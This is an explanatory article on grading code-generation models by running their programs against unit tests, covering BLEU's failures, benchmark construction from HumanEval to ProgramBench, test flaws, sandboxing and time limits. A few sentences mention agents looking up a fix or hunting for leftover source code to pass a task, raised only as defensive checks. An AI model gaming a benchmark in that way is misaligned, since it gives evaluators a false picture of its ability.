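# Evaluating code generation models by running their programs against unit tests

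## Why generated code is graded by running it

A code generation model is a language model that writes a program from a description of what the program should do, usually in English and sometimes with a few lines of starting code. To compare such models, researchers give them the same set of problems, called a benchmark, and count how many each model solves. There are too many answers for people to judge each one by reading it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a model write 200 programs for each of 164 problems, or 32,800 programs in total, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark.

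Generated code is graded by running it against unit tests. A unit test is a short automatic check that calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with what the problem description requires. A program earns credit if it passes every unit test for its problem, and none if it fails one or crashes. The grade does not depend on how the program is written. This has become the normal way to grade generated code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes pass@k, a score built on such tests, as the de facto standard.

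A task is one problem in a benchmark, made up of a description, any starting code, and the tests that grade the answer. A test is one check of a program's behaviour, and a test suite is all the tests that grade one task. Some writers use "test case" for a single check and others use it for a whole task, and the "test" field in OpenAI's published HumanEval files holds a task's entire suite. Another field in those files holds the reference solution, which is the answer that the benchmark's builders treat as correct. Hidden tests are tests that the model does not see while it writes the program.

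### One task and three programs

One HumanEval task asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The description includes three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should give 0. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions in the first list hold 5 and 7. Codex-12B, the largest model in the paper (OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a coding agent), passed the tests for this task on about 17% of its attempts. One of its successful programs was a single line, which with k as the name for the position reads:

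```
return sum(lst[k] for k in range(0,len(lst)) if k % 2 == 0 and lst[k] % 2 == 1)
```

Suppose that this line is the reference solution. A programmer with different habits might write a loop that takes every second element and adds up the odd ones:

```
total = 0
for x in lst[::2]:
    if x % 2:
        total += x
return total
```

The loop is also correct. Now change one character of the original line, the 0 after `range(`:

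```
return sum(lst[k] for k in range(1,len(lst)) if k % 2 == 0 and lst[k] % 2 == 1)
```

This near-copy starts at position 1, so it skips the first element and returns the wrong answer for every list that begins with an odd number.

Before running programs became common, researchers mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. The best-known score for this is BLEU, which came from machine translation. It cuts both texts into tokens (for code: names, numbers, operators, brackets) and counts the runs of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens that they share. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the formula, which with the usual equal weights comes to

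BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

pₙ is the share of the candidate's runs of length n that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference.

One of the near-copy's 35 tokens differs from the reference, so it shares 34 of 35 single tokens, 32 of 34 pairs, 30 of 33 triples and 28 of 32 runs of four, and its BLEU is 0.92. The loop shares 11 of its 23 tokens with the reference, but only two pairs (`lst [` and `% 2`) and no triples. BLEU multiplies these fractions, so the loop scores zero. Some implementations smooth the zeros and would give the loop a small positive score, but the near-copy would still score higher.

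| Program | Result for [5, 8, 7, 1] | Result for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | Result for [30, 13, 24, 321] | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 12 | 9 | 0 | |
| Reference line | 12 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Loop | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Near-copy | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.92 |

BLEU scores the broken program far higher than the working one. This happens more because of how programming languages work than because of any detail of the formula. A sentence with one odd word usually still conveys its meaning, whereas changing one character can change everything a program does. Chen and colleagues argue that the set of programs that behave exactly like the reference is also too large and complex for comparison with a single text to cover. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give a similar example using a function that recognises palindromes. A version with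 one character changed scored 0.99 for similarity to the original in appearance and 0.00 in behaviour, while a rewritten version scored 0.48 in appearance and 1.00 in behaviour.

### What happens with real model output

Handmade examples show only that such reversals are possible. To see whether they occur in practice, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU against the reference solution for all of Codex-12B's HumanEval programs, sampled at one fairly random setting. For four random tasks, they plotted the score distributions of the correct and wrong programs. The distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones, so no cut-off could have separated them.

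This evidence is limited because it covers only four tasks and is presented as plots, with no count of how often the order was wrong. It also relies on tests to identify the correct programs, and a few of those programs may have had errors that the tests missed. The programs labeled wrong don't have this problem, since each produced a different output from the reference on at least one input.

Larger studies also suggest that BLEU is a poor measure of whether a program works. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) compared, task by task, the average BLEU of a 137-billion-parameter model's programs with the share of them that solved the task, and found little correlation. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) scored each program against every human solution to the same problem and kept the best match, which should have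 helped programs in an unusual style. Even so, as the problems went from introductory to competition level, GPT-Neo's BLEU rose from 27.1 to 29.3, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to zero. A much smaller GPT-2 model, which solved about a third as many problems overall, had a higher BLEU than GPT-Neo on the two harder levels.

Those last gaps are under one point, though, and *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) found that differences below two points are often statistical noise. The BLEU scores are best read as showing no clear difference between the two models, although the tests did show one.

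However, *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports that text-matching scores, once averaged, follow the pass rate (the share of tasks on which a model's program passes all tests at a single attempt) rather closely, with a correlation of 0.92 for the best of them. The results in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) show a similar pattern. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues trained a model to translate functions between C++, Java and Python, and concluded that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness, but their six translation directions rank in the same order on both measures.

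The two findings are compatible. In the 2024 paper, the scores of individual correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, as they had for Codex. A stronger model tends to write code that is both more often correct and more like what people write, so the average score and the share of correct programs can rise together even when the score is nearly useless for judging any one program. The averages are also hard to interpret. Lachaux and colleagues' Python-to-Java translations earned a BLEU of 64.6 out of 100, but only 24.7% of them worked. Exact matching instead understated correctness, since only 3.1% of the C++-to-Java translations were identical to the reference but 60.9% returned the right outputs.

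Evtikhiev and Sokolov make the same point with a thought experiment. Every program from model A scores 50, which barely relevant code can reach, while model B scores 100 on half its programs and 0 on the rest. Model B is clearly the better choice, even though the two averages are equal.

*CodeBLEU* (2020) extends BLEU by giving extra weight to the language's keywords and comparing the programs' grammatical structure and how data moves between variables. In its developers' tests, it agreed with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 better than BLEU did. But when Dristi and Dwyer tested CodeBLEU and three newer scores on pairs of programs that behave identically, all four scores still varied with how similar the programs looked. In *CONCUR* (2026), Huang, Mahmud and colleagues evaluated 23 recent models on concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once, and also found that CodeBLEU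 did not reliably measure correctness.

Similarity still carries some information. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), every similarity score tested did clearly better than chance at identifying pairs of Python functions that behave alike when run. Language models acting as judges did best, though their verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt. But only about 2% of the pairs behaved alike. Among 10,000 such pairs, about 200 would be true matches, and a score that wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 490 false matches.

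Text matching still has two practical advantages over running code. It doesn't require tests, which someone has to write for every new language and kind of task, and it can distinguish between wrong answers. Evtikhiev and Sokolov compare two failed attempts to remove the empty values from a dictionary. One needs only a small fix and the other just lists the values, but a test suite scores both zero. *PROBE* (2026) still uses similarity scores to measure how close a failed attempt came. Researchers are slowly moving away from text-matching metrics. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal in code generation research, but Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation.

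### Programmers already work this way

Chen and colleagues argue that perhaps the most convincing reason to grade code by running it is that human developers judge code this way. In test-driven development, programmers turn the requirements into tests before writing the program, and they have succeeded when the program passes. Few organisations work this way, but most merge new code into a project only after it passes the project's unit tests. Programming contests and interview-practice sites judge submissions solely by hidden tests, running each program on inputs the programmer has never seen.

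Research on code generation had begun to borrow the contest method before HumanEval. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) collected 18,356 C++ programs from the contest site Codeforces, paid people to describe them line by line in pseudocode, and built a system that turned the pseudocode back into C++. The system could try up to 100 candidate programs against a set of public tests before it submitted one. The submission counted only if it compiled and passed both the public tests and a hidden set. The hidden tests are necessary because a system that searches until the public tests pass may find a program that works only on those inputs. Kulal and colleagues rejected BLEU and exact matching because code can be written differently and do the same thing. For example, `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` are equivalent when `b` is a Boolean. Chen and colleagues, who cite *SPoC* and the translation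 study as precedents, applied the measure to programs written from English descriptions.

### What a pass and a failure prove

The near-copy above returned the correct answer, 0, for [30, 13, 24, 321] because skipping the first element does no harm when that element is even. The program would pass any number of tests like this one, but a single list that begins with an odd number would prove it wrong.

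Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible input pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. He argued that certainty has to come from reasoning about the structure of a circuit or program, as in a formal proof.

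The maxim is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with few possible inputs can be checked on all of them, and that a passed test does establish correct behaviour on the input tried. A concurrent program, however, may pass on an input once and fail on the same input later, because its threads can run in different orders, and Huang and colleagues note that unit tests do not systematically explore those orders.

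A failed test shows that a program is wrong only if the test is valid, meaning that it requires nothing beyond what the description requires. Without the three examples in its description, the odd-elements task would be ambiguous about what "even positions" means. A program that counts positions from one, as most people do outside programming, would return 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1] and fail, although it follows the sentence. When Chen and colleagues gathered training tasks automatically, they found that some descriptions left the function underspecified, so a test could reject a valid solution.

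Test suites can therefore produce false accepts, where a wrong program passes every test, and false rejects, where a correct program fails at least one.

| | Passes every test | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | Credit deserved | False reject: score too low |
| Program is wrong | False accept: score too high | No credit, rightly |

The two errors push a model's score in opposite directions and can partly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the APPS benchmark, some problems had only two tests, and some of those problems allowed only the answers "YES" and "NO". Hendrycks and colleagues read through the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found that 8 of the programs were wrong. They reported a false-positive rate below 1% because they divided by the nearly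 900 two-test problems that the model had not truly solved. However, those 8 programs were two thirds of the 12 that passed. A weak model correctly solves few problems, so false positives can make up most of its score even when their rate is low.

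## Building the set of tasks

Besides a description and tests, a benchmark task needs starting code, an environment and a reference solution. Starting code specifies details that the tests rely on. A test that calls a function named `average`, for example, will fail a correct function named `mean`. The environment consists of the operating system, the language version and the installed libraries. A program can work with one version of a library and crash with the next, so without a fixed environment a model's score would depend partly on the computer running the tests. The reference solution shows that at least one program can pass the tests.

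Little public code comes with all these parts, and the parts often disagree. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* describes an attempt to reuse MathQA, a collection of mathematical word problems, each with a short program and a final answer. After translating the programs into Python, the Google researchers discarded 45% of the problems because the program's result did not match the answer. Tests are often missing too. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) found no tests in 59 of the 200 open-source projects they built their benchmark from. Even a complete problem may be unsuitable, because a model trained on public code may have seen its solution.

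### The parts of one HumanEval task

OpenAI distributes HumanEval as a file with five fields for each task. In task HumanEval/4, the model must write a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `task_id` | `HumanEval/4` |
| `prompt` | An import line, the header `def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: List[float]) -> float:` and a description in English |
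| `canonical_solution` | Two lines of code: one finds the mean, the other averages the distances from it |
| `test` | A function, `check(candidate)`, that tries several lists; for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the result must be within a millionth of 1 |
| `entry_point` | `mean_absolute_deviation` |

The model receives only the prompt and writes the rest of the function. The evaluation program joins the prompt and the model's text, adds the test field, and runs `check` on the function named in the last field. Inside `check`, that function is called `candidate`. In the test above, the mean of the list is 2.5, the four distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 1. The test allows a small margin because computers round most fractions. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can give results that differ in the last digit, and an exact comparison could reject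 one of them.

The tasks have no field for the environment because they need little more than Python, and OpenAI specifies only version 3.7 or later. The starting code sometimes includes more than a header. One prompt contains a complete function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and the model has to write the function that unscrambles it. Codex-12B passed that task on about 0.5% of its attempts, compared with 90% for a task that required adding 1 to every number in a list.

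### Writing tasks from scratch

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They knew of more than ten public GitHub repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model trained on those files might repeat a solution without working it out, so they wrote all 164 HumanEval tasks by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They compare some of the tasks to simple programming interview questions.

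Writing a task by hand ensures that nobody copied its text, but the underlying exercise may not be new, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, code that adds 1 to every number in a list surely existed on GitHub already. Handwritten tasks can still contain mistakes, and a few of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. The method is also slow, because a skilled person has to write every description, solution and test.

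Google's researchers had a larger group write the tasks for MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which they describe in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. For each task, they asked crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. The 974 resulting tasks mostly have one-sentence descriptions, and the median solution is five lines long. The workers could consult the internet, so they could easily reuse published exercises. None of the tests are hidden, because the prompt includes all three. A HumanEval prompt usually contains a few examples but not the test suite.

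The researchers read through the tasks and found that some descriptions were vague, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle. Some functions had odd inputs, such as a list and its length as separate arguments, and some tests depended on a step that the description didn't mention, such as converting a decimal number to a whole one. The researchers edited or removed flawed tasks until they had a set of 426 hand-checked tasks.

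One hundred tasks appear in both the original and the edited test sets. After the editing, the largest model's score on these tasks rose from 63% to 79%. Changes to the tasks alone therefore cut its apparent failures from 37 to 21, a drop of more than two fifths. Some of the gain may have come from clearer wording that made fair tasks easier, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks that were broken. But 16 points is often more than the gap between two competing models.

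### Taking problems from contests

Programming contest problems already have detailed descriptions and hidden tests. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and Codewars, along with 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. They used half the problems for training models and half for testing them. The test half averages 21.2 tests per problem, so the training half must average only about five.

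The problems were free, but preparing them took several student authors six months. Page layouts differed between sites, so the team wrote separate software to extract the text from each. They converted pictures of equations into text, removed problems that depended on a diagram, and searched for duplicates. They also had to build a grader that could handle both functions and complete programs, since some problems require a function that returns a value and others require a program that reads input and prints an answer.

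Contest tests are less likely than newly written tests to reject correct programs, because many people have already submitted solutions and would have complained. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore assumed, without checking, that APPS has no false rejects, which is plausible for tests that a site had used for years. Some problems had only two or three tests, which let wrong programs through. Contest problems also differ from most programming work. They average 293 words and define everything the programmer needs, while a working programmer usually has to find the relevant part of a large project first.

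### Mining a project's history

GitHub records how programmers change existing software. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue. A programmer then proposes a change in a pull request, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks. The issue's text is the description, the project as it stood before the change is the starting code, and the programmer's change is the reference solution, known as the gold patch.

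SWE-bench started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited a test file, which left 11,407. It split each change by file name, so that edits to test files became the tests and all other edits became the gold patch. It then ran the tests on the old code, applied the gold patch, and ran them again.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether a change resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A model's patch must pass both kinds. Jimenez and colleagues dropped every candidate that would not install or run properly or that had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks whose tests had crashed on the old code with the errors Python gives for a missing name. Such tests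 often call a function that the gold patch introduces, and a model given only the issue could match the function's name only by chance. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

Setting up the environments took the most manual work. Jimenez and colleagues made one for each release of each project, working out the Python version and libraries from its documentation. A single environment per project would not have run the older tasks, because a project's required libraries change over the years, and making one for each of thousands of candidate tasks would have taken too long. They also saved their own copies of the projects, because an owner can rewrite or delete a project's history and leave a task without its starting code.

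These tasks are far more realistic than HumanEval's. The average project has 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, and the average gold patch changes 33 of them. But the tasks are spread unevenly across projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, while Flask, which has a similar purpose, supplies 11. The number of fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the model has fixed the problem, also varies. A few tasks have hundreds, which raises the average to 9.1, but 60% have only one. A median of 51 other tests per task check that the model has not caused new problems.

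### Screening mined tasks by hand

The tests in a pull request are also poorly suited to judging a model's code. Their author wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a project to find the SWE-bench tasks that were still fair. OpenAI hired 93 software developers who knew Python, after testing applicants on 50 tasks that its own engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks.

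The reviewers gave each task two scores from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), one for how vague the description was and one for whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take and noted any other serious flaw. They approved a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its issue shows an expression that makes a function crash, and the test checks that the same expression now gives the right result. They rated a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn much worse. In the issue, a user points out that the program ignores a certain setting and asks whether something is missing. The test requires a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the issue.

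OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave either score a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process removed 68.3% in total. Some of the removed tasks were probably good. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a good task, and they made their mistakes independently, the rule would discard 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the good tasks. OpenAI accepted such losses so that it could trust the tasks it kept. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour.

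GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, each time using the best publicly available agent program that OpenAI tried. The new set's larger share of quick fixes explains part of the increase. But when OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated difficulty, scores had also risen within the groups, most clearly among the easier tasks, as one would expect if the review had removed tasks that no model could pass.

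The screening missed some faulty tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set because of these tests and because of contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor built by a different company.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tried to make mined tasks harder, fairer and less likely to appear in models' training data. They built 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and divided them into three sets. They published 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. They kept another 858, from 12 other open-source projects, private so that models that do well on the public set can later be tested on tasks their developers have never seen. The last 276 come from 18 private projects that Scale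 AI bought from startups. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, whereas SWE-bench has only Python.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This is a weaker safeguard than keeping the code private, because companies can still download it and train on it. Purchased code offers better protection, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks built from it.

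The team excluded very small changes. It also allowed no project more than 100 tasks, so that a model could not gain an advantage by knowing one project well. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in SWE-bench. Engineers built each environment by hand. The team then ran the tests on the gold patch several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Human reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description.

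They also rewrote the descriptions. Each has a problem statement, a list of requirements, and the names of any new functions or classes that the tests call. This addresses the kind of unfairness in the scikit-learn task, but it makes the work less realistic, because an ordinary bug report has no such list and finding out what the user needs is part of the job. Deng and colleagues chose to measure whether a model can carry out a detailed request. Even with this review, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

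Running tasks of this kind also takes a lot of storage. The Center for AI Safety needed 2.3 terabytes of environment images for the 731 public tasks in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, while HumanEval's 164 tasks fit in one small file.

### Machine-written tests

In ProgramBench, an agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) receives a finished program and its user documentation. The agent can run the program but not read its source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the database SQLite. Because the agent may use any programming language and organise the code however it likes, the tests can't call functions by name, as ordinary unit tests do. Instead, they run the whole program and examine what it prints, which files it creates and whether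 it reports an error.

Few projects have enough tests of this kind, so Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 build the tasks. The agent first compiled the original program, then read the source code, tried the program on various inputs, and wrote tests that recorded the results. One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses some random data, changes one byte in the compressed file, and checks that the tool detects the damage. Finally, the agent selected the user documentation and removed anything that revealed how the program worked internally.

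The number of tests the agent wrote depended heavily on its instructions. A single request for a comprehensive test suite produced an average of 28 tests per task, and six narrower requests produced 52. Yang and colleagues instead had the agent repeatedly measure which lines of the original code its tests had run, then write more tests for the lines they had missed. The finished benchmark has a median of 770 tests per task, about a fifth of them adapted from the projects' own tests. In a sample of 100 projects, the new suites ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

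However, a test can run a line of code without checking that it works. For example, if a test gives a program a file and checks only that it exits without an error, a program that does nothing will pass. Yang and colleagues measured this weakness with a dummy program that was obviously wrong. Without quality rules, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. They then added an automatic check for weak patterns, such as testing only whether the program exited normally, searching the output for a very short piece of text, or accepting any of several results. The agent had to revise whatever the check flagged. This lowered the dummy's average to 3.7%. In a suite of 770 tests, that would reduce the number of tests that the dummy passed from about 142 to 28. The team deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

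Four strong models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests but kept the same ranking, so the weak tests had been inflating every model's share of passed tests. Checking tests with a dummy program that does nothing catches only the crudest weakness, because a test that rejects the dummy may still accept a program that is nearly right.

The machine-written tests may also be unfair, because their author could read the source code and the agent attempting the task cannot. Yang and colleagues say that the agent can discover any behaviour by running the program, and that their audit of all 200 tasks found no test of an undocumented command. But the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling genetic sequences, cover two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that according to the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* are missing from the supplied documentation. One case doesn't show that the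 problem is common, but it matters for that task, because a model must pass every test to solve a ProgramBench task and would have to guess that these commands exist.

A comment under the essay also objects that the original program fails about 10% of the tests written for one task. This is less serious, since the builders find those tests by running the original program, and the benchmark ignores them. When ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues evaluated had solved a task. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved one a week later, so at least one task is possible.

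Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks with the same format and more checks. The tests for each program come from up to 15 separate runs using five different models, so one model's blind spots are less likely to determine what the tests cover. Several runs often test the same behaviour, so Vetto removes duplicates. These tasks also report the share of tests passed, so a model could otherwise earn credit many times for one simple feature.

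Vetto uses other agents to look for faults in the compiled program, the environment and the tests. Some of these agents try to cheat, for instance by finding leftover source code. When one finds a fault that seems repairable, another agent fixes it and the task goes through the same check again. People take over after repeated failures and make the final decision on each task. These steps address the known weaknesses of ProgramBench, but Vetto is describing its own product. An outside audit like those of the SWE-bench family would be the best evidence for it.

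### Comparing the methods

| Method | Example | Tests per task | Cost | Realism | Main weakness of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by specialists | HumanEval, 164 tasks | 7.7 on average | Skilled work on every task | Short functions | Few inputs |
| Written by crowdworkers | MBPP, 974 tasks | 3 | Less skilled work, then editing | Short functions | Very few inputs, all visible to the model |
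| Taken from contests | APPS, 10,000 tasks | 21.2 on average in the test half | Six months of cleaning | Self-contained puzzles | Some tasks have only two or three |
| Mined from project history | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | 120.8 on average, 9.1 of them fail-to-pass | Mostly automatic, with handmade environments | Real changes to large projects | Written for one particular solution |
| Written by an agent | ProgramBench, 200 tasks | 770 (median) | At most $9 of model use per task | Whole programs, but an unusual assignment | May check behaviour that is hard to discover |

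Models have made mining very cheap. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents a system that builds environments automatically and checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the system turned 269 of 671 issues into working tasks at an average of $0.045 each. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, all collected without manual checking. Collections this large are useful for training models, where some bad tasks may do little harm. However, a working task can still be unfair. Every task that OpenAI's reviewers rejected had already passed SWE-bench's automatic checks, so human review now accounts for most of the cost of a trustworthy benchmark.

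Some builders have gone back to writing tasks themselves. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, which has 113 new tasks set in 91 existing open-source projects. Its builders wrote the reference solutions themselves and never added them to the projects, so the solutions don't appear in the projects' public history. This approach combines a realistic setting with HumanEval's protection against copying, but it yields far fewer tasks than mining does.

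### HumanEval in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the strongest models. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each. *MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 91.0% for GPT-4o, which leaves about 15 of the 164 tasks unsolved, and little difference between leading models. Models have improved greatly since then. Because some of the tasks contain errors, differences in the last few points may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the models' ability. Developers now compare their best models mainly on tasks set in whole projects.

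The benchmark is still popular. In September 2026, the download counter for OpenAI's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, stood at about 300,000. The benchmark is small, free and quick to run. In OpenAI's example, grading 32,800 programs takes about 16 minutes. This makes it suitable for testing small models that still fail many of the tasks, tracking a model during training, and checking that a new evaluation system works before using it on a more expensive benchmark. A high score is now only a minimum requirement for a strong model.

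HumanEval's approach has lasted better than its tasks. Dai and colleagues studied the mistakes that models made on HumanEval. They then had 12 people with advanced computer science degrees write 210 harder functions, with an average of 14 tests each. They banned copied and reworded problems, searched the internet for matches, and replaced six tasks that a contamination detector had flagged. They keep the tests and solutions on their own server, where other researchers submit programs for grading. GPT-4o scored 51.1% on the new tasks.

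### A builder's checklist

1. Record where each task came from, its date and its licence. Save a copy of the starting code, since the original may change or disappear.
2. Ask a programmer who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution to solve the task from the description. Any question they have to ask points to a gap in the description.
3. List every name, message and output format that the tests require. Add the missing ones to the description or loosen the tests.
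4. Store the environment as an image with fixed library versions. Remove the project's later history and block access to the website that hosts its code, because agents may look up the fix.
5. Run the tests on the starting code. At least one must fail, and it should fail because the behaviour is wrong, not because a name or library is missing.
6. Run the tests on the reference solution several times. If the results vary, fix the cause or drop the task.
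7. Run the tests on a dummy program and rewrite or delete those that it passes. In tasks based on an existing project, exempt the regression tests, which are supposed to pass on unchanged code.
8. Write a second correct solution in a different style. If it fails, the tests probably require something that the description does not.
9. Have at least two people review each task independently, and decide beforehand whether one objection is enough to remove it.
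10. Remove duplicate tasks and limit how many come from any one project.
11. Keep a comparable set of tasks private, for checking high scores on the public ones.
12. Give each release a version number and publish every correction, because scores from before and after a correction are not comparable.

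## Running the programs and computing the score

For each task, an evaluation program sends the description to the model, extracts the code from the reply, runs the tests on that code in isolation, and records a pass or a failure. It then combines the results from all tasks into a score. Each step has settings that can change the outcome, so two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

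### From the model's reply to a runnable program

Without a stopping rule, Codex would finish a HumanEval function and go on to write more functions or statements, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output at the first unindented line that began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or `#`. This works for most short functions, but it discards any helper function that the model places below the main one.

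Newer models usually mix code with explanation, so the evaluation program first has to extract the code. If it extracts the wrong part of the reply, a correct program fails. A model that can solve a problem may also fail because of formatting. Hendrycks and colleagues found syntax errors in about 59% of GPT-3's solutions to introductory APPS problems, but in only about 3% of GPT-Neo's. They had trained GPT-Neo on APPS, while GPT-3 had only two examples in its prompt. Some of GPT-3's programs would have worked with the right formatting, so its near-zero score partly reflects the unfamiliar format.

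An agent may work for hours instead of giving a single reply, and the evaluation program grades the results of the agent's work. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Isolating the program

A generated program might accidentally delete files or reproduce the kind of malicious code found on GitHub. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. They wanted to stop programs from altering the host computer, installing software that keeps running afterwards, accessing sensitive data, or sending data out.

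The sandbox ran programs in containers, which have their own files and libraries. An ordinary container still shares some resources with the host, and a malicious program could use them to break out. Chen and colleagues chose gVisor, which gives the program an imitation of those resources. Firewall rules blocked every network connection except those that controlled the experiment. In its published HumanEval code, OpenAI disabled the line that executes programs, so that users have to read a safety warning before they enable it.

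Isolation also helps keep the score accurate. If two programs share a folder, a file left by the first can change whether the second passes. Using a fresh container for each run prevents this.

### Time limits and recorded outcomes

A program with an endless loop would never finish, so every evaluation needs a time limit. In programming contests, the limit also tests whether a solution is efficient. The practice site CSES usually allows one second and 512 megabytes of memory per test, according to *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024).

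Chen and colleagues set a three-second time limit when they tested Codex on APPS. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems. The figure would have been 7.9% if they had also accepted programs that timed out on some tests but gave no wrong answers.

OpenAI's HumanEval code records each program as "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and gives credit only for "passed". Agents can fail in more ways, and some failures have nothing to do with the agent. *SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts time-outs, missing patches and failed tests against the agent. It excludes runs in which the model's provider or the grading system broke down, and reports how many it excluded. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) similarly counts a run if the agent itself causes the system to run out of memory, but not if a failure of the model's online service interrupts the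 run.

Excluding broken runs is fair only if breakdowns are random. If they mostly affect large tasks that need a lot of memory, excluding those runs makes the benchmark easier. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands to complete tasks such as compiling old software or training a small model. They left out roughly 27% of their runs because of infrastructure failures. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, also because of infrastructure problems. A model that passed 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

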